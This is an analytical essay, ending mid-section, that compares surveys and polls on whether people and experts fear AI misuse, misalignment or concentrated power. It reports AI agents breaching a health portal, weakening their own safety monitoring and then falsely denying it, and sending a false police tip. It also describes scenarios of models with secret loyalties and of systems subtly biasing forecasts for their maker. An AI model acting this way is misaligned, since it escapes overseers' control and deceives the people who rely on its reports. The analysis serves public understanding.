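Some of the most alarming figures come from questions about a single danger. In August 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a new group that campaigns for AI regulation, released a poll it had paid YouGov to conduct. Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023) reports that 83% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and 72% wanted to slow down its development and use.

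YouGov's involvement gives some assurance about the sample, but the institute had an interest in which results got attention. The bigger problem is that the 83% figure covers only harm caused "accidentally", so it can't show whether voters feared accidents more than deliberate attacks. Believing that something *could* happen is also a much weaker view than expecting it, since a voter who thought the chance was one in a thousand could honestly agree.

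Vague wording has a similar effect. In December 2025, YouGov found that 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could pose "a threat to humanity". A few months later, only 45% were concerned that it would end the human race. Respondents could count mass unemployment, widespread false information or a dictatorship as a threat to humanity, and didn't have to decide which they meant.

The Alan Turing Institute (2023) published a British survey about 17 uses of AI, ranging from detecting cancer, which nine in ten people thought beneficial, to autonomous weapons. The most worrying uses were advanced robotics such as driverless cars (72% concerned) and autonomous weapons (71%). Someone who worries about driverless cars may be thinking of a crash (an accident), a hacker (misuse) or a taxi driver's job (neither). Because the survey covered uses of AI rather than causes of harm, the near tie between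 driverless cars and weapons reveals little about which cause people fear most.

A single question covering both risks would compare them better than separate polls do. In April 2023, YouGov found 46% concerned about extinction, while the polling company Ipsos found 76% of Americans concerned about deepfakes driving misinformation, according to MarketingProfs. Misinformation is a common harm and much less severe than extinction, so the 30-point gap would probably narrow, and might reverse, if both questions described a disaster of the same size.

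### Pew's experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults with a separate survey of 1,013 AI experts. The experts' work was directly related to AI, and they had been researchers or presenters at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024.

The experts were far more enthusiastic than the public. The technology publication eWeek reported that 47% of them were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Only 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. The gap was even larger on work, where 73% of experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Respondents' concerns included job losses and impersonation.

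These figures don't show that experts think AI is safe, because Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern, and someone can be very concerned but even more excited. Up to 38% of the experts felt the two equally, the same share as among the public. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, by Bao and colleagues, that measured risks and benefits separately. In it, 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. This fits O'Donovan and colleagues' own finding that researchers and the British public largely agreed on the harms of AI but not on its benefits.

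According to Pew Research Center, both the experts and the public also wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would not go far enough. Personal control here means control over how companies and governments use AI in people's lives. Someone who wants to opt out of an automated decision may never have considered whether engineers could switch off a system that resisted them, so the agreement does not show how either group would rank misalignment against misuse.

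## 2025 and early 2026: Experts give more weight to concentration of power

Surveys before 2025 usually listed concentration of power as one of many risks, or left respondents to count it as misuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) then described how it could happen, in as much detail as Bostrom had for misalignment. Forethought, an AI strategy research institute, published their report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, in April. They argued that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They considered heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects the most likely to try.

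### How AI could replace a plotter's accomplices

Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, a coup fails. AI could remove this check if it became better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, because a plotter could then use AI systems in place of people who might object.

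Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a few people could come to command such a workforce:

1. The leaders of an institution make its AI systems loyal to them personally. An army might, for example, train its systems to obey the president rather than the law.
2. Somebody trains AI systems to have a secret loyalty. The systems seem to serve the public or the army, as a spy would, while working for somebody else. If they help to build the next generation of AI, they could pass the loyalty on.
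3. A few officials or executives keep the most capable systems to themselves. They use superhuman planning, persuasion and hacking to gain power gradually, until they are strong enough to stage a coup.

The third route works best if one AI project is far ahead of the others, which could happen if AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves quickly. Davidson studied how fast that improvement might be before he turned to coups, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The old objection to Bostrom's story, that no single project will get far ahead, weakens this route too. It has less force against the first route, because a president with robot soldiers loyal only to the president doesn't need better AI than other countries have.

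In all three cases, the AI systems do what somebody wants them to do. Making AI reliably obedient would solve much of the problem of misalignment, but it would also give someone plotting to seize power more dependable AI systems to use. Secret loyalties are harder to classify as misalignment or misuse. If an army's AI systems were secretly working for the company that built them, a general would call them misaligned, even though they were doing exactly what the company's chief executive wanted.

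A human takeover could also turn into an AI takeover. In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to entrust it to AI systems and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. If the systems were misaligned, they could then seize power for themselves. Survey respondents asked whether humans or AI would be responsible would have no obvious way to classify this case.

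80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, acknowledges in *Extreme power concentration* that the scenarios may sound far-fetched. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and armies will probably be careful with autonomous weapons. But the fear of losing a war could lead armies to deploy AI before testing it properly, and even rigorous tests might miss a secret loyalty. In several past coups, a few battalions were enough to take power, though they depended on persuading the rest of the armed forces not to intervene.

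Misalignment could even protect people against a coup, because a plotter who expected AI systems to turn on their master would be less likely to use them. Like Bostrom's argument, this one rests on reasoning about systems that did not exist when it was written, so it can show that a danger is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They recommend that governments oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that secret loyalties in one company's AI can't spread through the whole state.

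Some of these measures would also help against misalignment, since an audit that finds a secret loyalty might also find a goal that nobody intended. Others involve a trade-off. For example, giving more people access to the most capable AI makes it harder for a few to dominate the rest, but may make it easier for a terrorist to build a weapon.

### Why 80,000 Hours changed its list

80,000 Hours publishes a list of the problems on which it thinks an additional person can do the most good. "Risks from artificial intelligence" had been at the top since 2016, and its article on that entry was mainly about AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In 2025, the organisation added "AI-enabled power grabs" as a separate problem near the top. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that other dangers had become apparent as AI advanced.

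It gives two main reasons for the addition. AI could let those who control it, such as companies, governments or armies, gain extraordinary power and perhaps keep it. Secret loyalties could also make this hard to notice.

Concentration of power was partly an existing concern that 80,000 Hours had moved up its list. The organisation had previously included "risks of stable totalitarianism" among its emerging challenges, and it says that this entry covered similar ground. The new article focused on the scenarios that the organisation considered most severe and urgent, and included small groups whose rule wouldn't be totalitarian in the usual sense.

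The organisation was unsure how likely or severe power grabs might be, and did not conclude that they were more dangerous than misaligned AI. It thought that working on them might be even more valuable than working on AI takeover, because so few people were working on power grabs. It also said that the problem might prove less pressing after more people had studied it, or might add little danger if people dealt with the other problems on the list.

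80,000 Hours later renamed the problem "extreme power concentration", which it defines as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Seizing one government isn't enough to meet this definition. Besides coups, the later article describes two slower ways that power could become this concentrated. In the first, the owners of AI become so rich that they can ignore or control governments. A government that got most of its taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to care about citizens whose work it no longer needed. In the second, people come to depend on AI for information and advice, and no longer understand what is happening well enough to resist.

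The article combines these routes in a story about a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 its systems become as good as people at AI research. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. When the president tries to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. The models run on Apex's systems, which favour the company too subtly for anyone to detect. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

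This story involves no coup, so a poll about AI-enabled coups could miss it. Many respondents might also call it a structural risk, because it depends on automation and fear of a rival as well as on ambitious executives.

80,000 Hours concludes that the overall effect of concentrated power on other AI risks is unclear. Concentration might reduce some of them, because a developer with no competitors would have less reason to skimp on safety and fewer people would have access to AI that could design a bioweapon. But the organisation argues that regulation and international agreements could reduce these dangers without handing power to a few people, and that the struggle to become the single winner might make everyone more reckless.

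80,000 Hours ranked concentration of power near the top of its list of problems, but advised most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly. It reasoned that nobody yet knew what would work, and that badly planned efforts might give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power. By its count, only a few dozen people were working on the problem, and there had been one public round of grants. So a problem can rank highly because it is neglected and still have little room for new recruits.

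### The Delphi study

The fullest comparison of all three causes comes from the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. The 272 participants came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They included bank risk managers and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

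In September 2025, the experts rated 24 risks over the next five years and could explain their reasons. In October and November, they saw charts of the group's answers along with other people's comments, and could change their ratings. About four-fifths (214) completed all three rounds.

The experts considered two futures. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no new measures against AI's risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The last column of the table comes from a separate question, in which the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most.

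| Risk | Experts in this area | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Among top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% | about 18% |

Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lower the figure for misalignment by eight points, to 9%, so it must have started at about 17%, or between 16% and 18% allowing for rounding.

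The experts gave power centralization and misalignment about the same chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave weapons and cyberattacks a slightly higher chance, but the estimates are too uncertain to support a ranking, and a different group of experts might have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval is 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and the estimate for misalignment lies well inside both.

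The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so each estimate comes from a different group. People who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from environmental harm at 17%, according to *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land. The estimate for misalignment was the same, but only 34 participants had expertise in environmental harm.

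### What counted as a catastrophe

The experts in the Delphi study gave much higher probabilities than the 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 that AI experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament. But the Delphi study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, while the tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths.

The financial threshold is low enough to affect the ranking. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. At that rate, one of these risks would cause more than $50 billion in damage over the next five years, over half the new threshold. Cybercrime could therefore reach the threshold by growing steadily, while a misaligned system would probably have to do something new. A higher threshold might have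 ranked misalignment higher.

The scale may also understate the danger of coups. It classed "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic, but put a "breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover" one level lower, at "severe". When an event could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech's notes on the ratings. A coup that people reversed after a few years would therefore be only "severe", unless it killed more than a million people or did catastrophic damage of another kind.

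"Power centralization" covers much more than coups. The experts read a definition about power and resources becoming concentrated in certain groups, "leading to inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality". A few technology companies growing very rich would fit it. One expert, quoted by PPC Land, noted that the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had roughly quadrupled in five years to about 38%. An expert thinking of that trend and another imagining a military coup would have given their estimates under the same heading.

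The highest-rated category, "dangerous capabilities", is even broader. Saeri and colleagues explain that such capabilities can cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, whereas "weapons and cyberattacks" requires a person to use AI as a weapon. An expert who feared that an AI system would deceive its developers and copy itself could count this under either dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% belongs to each cause.

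The experts disagreed particularly about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no historical record on which to base an estimate. Before the third round, participants rating misalignment read an AI-written summary of earlier comments. Some experts thought harmful misalignment was unlikely but could quickly become catastrophic, while others thought current types of AI couldn't have goals of their own. An average of 17% can include both very high estimates and estimates close to zero.

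### Mitigations and top concerns

With mitigations, experts' estimate for misalignment fell by nearly half, from about 17% to 9%, while their estimate for power centralization fell only from 18% to 11%. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations developing AI are also best placed to profit from it. The difference between the two reductions is small, though, and each expert had to guess what "pragmatic" efforts would involve. Saeri and colleagues also caution that risks with higher starting estimates have more room to fall, but power centralization started at least as high as misalignment, so this doesn't explain the difference.

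These figures don't show where a donor's money would do the most good, because the experts didn't say how much the mitigations would cost or which of them would work. Misalignment fell by eight points and power centralization by seven, but either risk could be cheaper to reduce.

The question about top concerns allows a fairer comparison, since everyone could choose from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralization second, followed by disinformation and influence (22.1%). PPC Land reported misalignment's share as 18%, but it may have attached that figure to the wrong risk. The same article lists fraud and scams as the top concern, at 27%, while Saeri and colleagues list weapons and cyberattacks first.

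If the 18% is right, a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would seldom produce the nine-point gap between weapons and misalignment, but could easily produce the five- or six-point gap between power centralization and misalignment. The study is therefore evidence that these experts were more concerned about misuse than about misalignment, but it is weaker evidence about concentrated power.

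How the list divides the risks also affects the ranking. Three of the 24 entries were explicitly about misuse (weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation and influence, and fraud), and only one was specifically about misalignment. The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers, by contrast, had three scenarios about misalignment and one about misuse. People who feared misuse in 2025 had to divide their three choices among more entries, which would tend to lower each entry's share, and weapons still came first. But having more entries also gave misuse more chances to take first place.

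Concentrated power may also have been split between entries. The entry for disinformation and influence also covered surveillance, censorship and propaganda, which an authoritarian government would use to stay in power. Inequality and unemployment had a separate entry, although the definition of power centralization mentions inequality.

### Where 59 specialists wanted more effort

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people who were about to attend. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit, a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%.

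The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to various problems. Answers ran from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average was +0.78 for AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, and −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover. 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more effort on human takeover.

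The respondents were judging marginal priority, which depends partly on how much effort a problem already gets, so their answers don't show that they consider human takeover more dangerous than misaligned AI. Suppose misaligned takeover is three times as likely as human takeover, but twenty times as many people are working to prevent it. If a 1% increase in staff reduces either risk by the same percentage, one more person would do nearly seven times as much good (20 ÷ 3) working on human takeover. Someone who believed these invented numbers would answer "more" for human takeover while still considering misalignment by far the greater danger.

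Some respondents said they had reasoned this way, and none of their reasons requires a change in the estimated risk. One called all the problems extremely important and answered mainly by which seemed most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies were likely to deal with it, and more on the risk of an authoritarian state, because those agencies might help create one. A third favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.

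The organisers also asked when there would be an even chance that AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. Respondents who gave 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned takeover, and those who gave a later date leaned substantially towards fewer. The slight overall preference for fewer resources came almost entirely from the second group, so inviting more people who expected human-level AI soon could have reversed it.

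The survey doesn't show why the two groups differed. People who expect human-level AI soon may think alignment research has too little time left, while others may expect it to succeed without extra help. In their essays for the summit, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought it could be solved and that developers had fixed many of the worrying signs in recent models, while others thought current models were already meaningfully misaligned. Those more optimistic about alignment would have more reason to ask who will control the AI.

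### The objection about the memos

After the organisers published the results, a critic objected that the survey had mainly measured the influence of a few people. He said the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas. Prominent members of that group had then written widely read memos in favour of more work on human takeover, which the organisers had put on the reading list. He argued that presenting the survey as the view of AI safety's leaders would make an existing opinion look independently supported. He guessed that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

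One of the organisers agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk, that some of its talks and some of its most popular memos emphasised human takeover, and that some people answered the survey after reading the memos. But the organisers had recommended memos only at first, and then ordered them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned AI received many votes, while some that the organisers had picked did not. He thought that many attendees had considered these questions long before the event, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, although he did not have complete data.

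The votes show that the idea was popular, but not whether it was popular before people read about it. A better test would compare people who answered before opening the memos with people who answered after. That still wouldn't settle the objection about who was invited, because people who already agreed would give similar answers whether or not they had read the memos.

The same critic found the question confusing. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, where more resources for one problem meant fewer for another. Others may have wanted every field to grow. In the first case, −0.14 suggests a small cut for work on misaligned takeover, but in the second it may only mean that this work should grow more slowly. With 59 respondents, an average so close to zero could also be due to chance. The gap of almost one point between human takeover and misaligned takeover is more reliable, because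 respondents in both cases would give their highest scores to the problems they most wanted to expand.

### Has the ranking changed?

No panel answered the same question before and after these arguments spread. The 2020 survey of AI safety researchers was about the causes of an existential catastrophe and had no separate option for concentrated power. The Delphi experts were a much broader group and considered much smaller disasters over a five-year horizon. The summit's attendees were deciding where to send resources. Someone whose views never changed could have answered all three surveys and appeared to become more worried about concentrated power.

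The list of problems kept by 80,000 Hours is the clearest record of a change, because the same organisation moved concentration of power from its emerging challenges to a place near the top. To explain the move, 80,000 Hours cites the general progress of AI and the ways people might exploit it, but no attempt to seize power with AI.

The sources of this shift were also closely connected. 80,000 Hours recorded a podcast about the coup report with one of its authors, and the summit's attendees came from a community in which many people follow both organisations. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. The Delphi panel was more independent, but its definition of power centralization was the furthest from a coup. Saeri and colleagues recommend tracking experts' judgements as AI improves. Surveying the same people again with the same 24 definitions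 would be the first direct test of whether their ranking is changing.

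## April to December 2026: Hacking models, misbehaving agents and the polls

For most of the period since 2008, people ranking the dangers of AI had to imagine systems that did not exist yet, but in 2026 they had real cases to consider. AI companies reported that their models had become much better at hacking and that some had done things nobody asked them to do. Pollsters questioned Americans about AI for much of the year, so it is possible to check which events people could have known about when they answered.

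### What the public learned, and when

| When it became public | Event | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts a new model because of its hacking ability | Misuse |
| September | An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health portal in June comes to light | Misalignment |
| September | Heads of AI companies call for a slowdown | Both |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic report unintended actions by their agents | Misalignment |
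| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic announce weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography | Misuse |

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

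The restriction was meant to keep attackers away from the model, but it is also relevant to concentration of power, because it left an unusually strong hacking tool with one company and the organisations it had chosen. Davidson and colleagues had described this trade-off a year earlier in their report on coups.

The Australian case involved an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by using websites and running programs. In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach was a case of misalignment if, as seems likely, nobody asked the agent to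 break in.

Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it of "gambling with our lives". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the leading American AI companies to slow down together. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the essay, which The New York Times covered on 12 September. President Trump called such warnings a "hoax", according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). He met technology executives at the White House on 29 September.

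The researcher said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". This fits an AI takeover better than a terrorist attack, but could describe either. The public may have learned something about what insiders believed from the warnings, but they were not new incidents.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

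On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

These reports are evidence of misalignment on roughly the same scale as the coding system that deletes a program's tests. They show that widely used models sometimes do things nobody intended, and that at least one later gave a false account of what it had done. They don't show that any of the agents sought power, which the argument for AI takeover depends on.

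OpenAI announced on 8 October that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). People following AI would have heard about misuse and misalignment within a day or two of each other.

On 5 December, the two companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The obvious worry is that a criminal or a hostile state will find the same weaknesses, but a misaligned system with this skill would also be more dangerous. An expert in the Delphi study could have counted the skill under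 "dangerous capabilities" without choosing between misuse and misalignment.

### Quinnipiac's forced choice

On 30 September, Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll that asked Americans to choose between misuse and misalignment, which few pollsters had done before. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

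In the same poll, 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac put this figure in its headline and opened its announcement with recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Only a third of respondents chose autonomous agents as the greater concern, but a hurried reader might conclude that nearly three-quarters of Americans feared rogue AI most.

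All three figures can be right because the 73% measures how many people are concerned, while the other two measure which of two dangers concerns them more. A person can be very concerned about both and still have to pick one. This invented split of 100 Americans would produce all of Quinnipiac's results:

| Invented split | More concerned about humans | More concerned about agents | Neither, or no opinion | Total |
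|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about human survival | 36 | 29 | 8 | 73 |
| Not concerned, or no opinion | 16 | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Total | 52 | 33 | 15 | 100 |

Many other splits, though not all, would also fit these figures. Only 33 people in 100 chose agents, so at least 40 of the 73 who were concerned about human survival did not. Another 52 were more concerned about human users than about agents, and since 73 and 52 add up to 125, at least 25 of them must also have been concerned about human survival.

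The wording also helps explain the results. The survival question was about "future AI systems" and didn't specify whether anyone would be directing them. Someone who feared a dictator with an AI-designed plague could answer "very concerned" to that question and still choose humans in the forced choice. The forced choice was about AI agents, which companies were already selling, so a respondent might also have thought AI itself would become a bigger danger than people only later.

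Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. A forced choice can't show that, because it doesn't measure how strongly people lean. If the 52% who chose harm by people all found the decision difficult, and the 33% who chose agents all found it obvious, the average American could be more worried about agents.

Still, more people chose humans, and the 19-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. Quinnipiac interviewed about 1,400 adults for its previous AI poll, and in a sample of that size chance could plausibly produce a gap of only about six points.

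The "humans" option was also broad enough to cover terrorists, fraudsters, armies and a president who cancels elections, so the 52% combines misuse with concentration of power. If Quinnipiac had listed a government or company using AI to take control as a third option, the 52% might have split into, say, 30% and 22%, which would have put agents first with 33%. The poll is good evidence that more Americans worry about deliberate human action than about autonomous AI, but it doesn't show how misalignment ranks against misuse and concentration of power separately.

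### What Americans thought of the humans

Other answers suggest that some respondents had the AI companies in mind. In the September poll, 74% had little or no trust in these companies' leaders. In a CBS News (2026) poll conducted from 13 to 15 May, 78% thought AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power. The same share thought they were trying to replace human workers, but 71% also thought they were trying to advance science and medicine.

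Wanting more power is a much weaker accusation than plotting to seize control of a country, and most people would probably say that oil companies and supermarkets want more power too. But the answer suggests that when Americans think about who might misuse AI, they may think of its makers as well as terrorists.

People also disagree about which human uses of AI are harmful. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it, but 56% of Republicans were in favour while 72% of Democrats were opposed. Republicans and Democrats who chose "humans" in September may therefore have been afraid of different people.

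### No earlier ranking to compare

Quinnipiac had also polled 1,397 American adults about AI from 19 to 23 March, before Anthropic restricted Mythos. That poll didn't include the forced choice or the question about human survival that Quinnipiac asked in September, so the two polls can't show whether concern about autonomous agents changed relative to concern about human users.

One broad question appeared in both polls, and the answers hardly changed. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. The share had been only 44% in April 2025, so Americans had become more pessimistic before any of the events in the table. The question was about daily life, though, and people may not count a breached government portal or a distant threat of extinction as part of that.

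The March poll also asked how concerned people were about AI in general, and 38% were very concerned. In September, the same share were very concerned about human survival. The March answers could also reflect fears about jobs, schools and privacy, so the matching figures do not show that everyone who was very concerned about AI in March was thinking of extinction.

Those who felt they knew the most about AI were the most likely to be very concerned. The share was 50% among people who said they knew "a great deal" and 31% among those who said "hardly anything". This doesn't show that learning about AI makes people more concerned, because concerned people may also read more about it.

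### The other September polls

Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults in September and published the results on the 16th, four days after the New York Times covered Amodei's essay. According to Landymore, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could, while 22% saw very little risk or none. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked the results to the recent warnings from industry figures.

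The word "could" makes the 17% hard to interpret, as it did for the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll result. In the question, AI itself does the destroying, which points towards misalignment but doesn't exclude someone using AI as a weapon. Most respondents did not dismiss AI leaders' warnings as a marketing stunt, but 26% did.

Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This question is closer to misalignment than Politico's because it excludes harm by people using AI. The result is compatible with Quinnipiac's 33%, since a majority can worry about a danger that only a minority ranks first.

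From 18 to 21 September, soon after the slowdown call, The Economist and YouGov asked Americans how serious AI's risks were. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. A question about "AI risks" in general covers job losses and deepfakes as well as catastrophe, so the rise in concern that YouGov reported may have had little to do with how people ranked misuse against misalignment.

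The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published a poll on 8 October in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

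Support for keeping AI under human control may reflect fear of misalignment, but it doesn't show that people rank misalignment above other risks. The question asked what the government should do, and people could call every goal important without giving anything up. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver, Ron Theusch, whose biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which, he said, robots "came back and killed everybody". Someone like him could want AI under human control and still name jobs as his main concern.

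Pollsters also asked whether to slow AI down, and the options they offered again affected the answers. Politico found 48% in favour of pausing development outright. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Neither result shows whether people feared misalignment or misuse, because a slowdown might help against either.

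### Five answers about extinction

Pollsters asked about the end of humanity in at least five ways in 2026:

| Interviews or publication | Pollster | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March–2 April | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| 29 May–3 June | The Argument | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Published 16 September | Politico | At least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
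| Published 30 September | Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| 9–13 October | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% |

Differences in the polls' wording explain most of the apparent surge in fear over the summer and collapse in October. A person who thinks AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity would probably be concerned and might call the chance moderate, but would not call it likely. That person would have been outside the 27% in June but could have joined the majority in September without changing their mind.

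In December 2025, before any of the September warnings, YouGov had found 77% concerned that AI could pose "a threat to humanity", so the later 73% does not show that the warnings raised fear of extinction. The later poll's wording, "threaten human survival", describes something worse, so fear could have risen even though the figures are similar.

People may also have these fears without acting on them. In June, The Argument, an American magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters about extinction from AI and about their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% named AI as one of the two. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of all voters surveyed, did not name it. Some may have felt that voting wouldn't help. Others probably chose "likely" without thinking much about what it implied.

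### Fear of hacking, with no hacker named

The ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October is the most useful one for telling several kinds of risk apart. The pollsters questioned 2,545 adults, with a margin of error of two percentage points, according to 960 WELI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). They asked which possible results of AI's growth were a "high risk", and ABC News gives these shares:

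| Possible result of AI's growth | "High risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranked first, but the wording doesn't specify whether a person or an AI system would be responsible. Respondents might have imagined criminals using a powerful model if they remembered the Mythos restriction, or an agent breaking in by itself if they had read about Medicare. Earlier polls about cyberattacks mostly measured fear of human attackers, because AI systems weren't yet breaking into anything on their own, but by October 2026 hacking could count as either misuse or misalignment.

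Concern about hacking was not new either. In a 2018 survey, Americans ranked AI cyberattacks among the four challenges, out of 13, most likely to affect large numbers of people. The two surveys used different questions, so comparing them can't show how much the events of 2026 increased concern.

The third item has a similar problem. People could lose the ability to make decisions because they depend on AI for everything, even if no system resists human control. 80,000 Hours and Christiano had both described catastrophic forms of such dependence, but a respondent may have had something much smaller in mind, such as a teenager who can't choose a film without asking a chatbot.

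### Did the events change people's minds?

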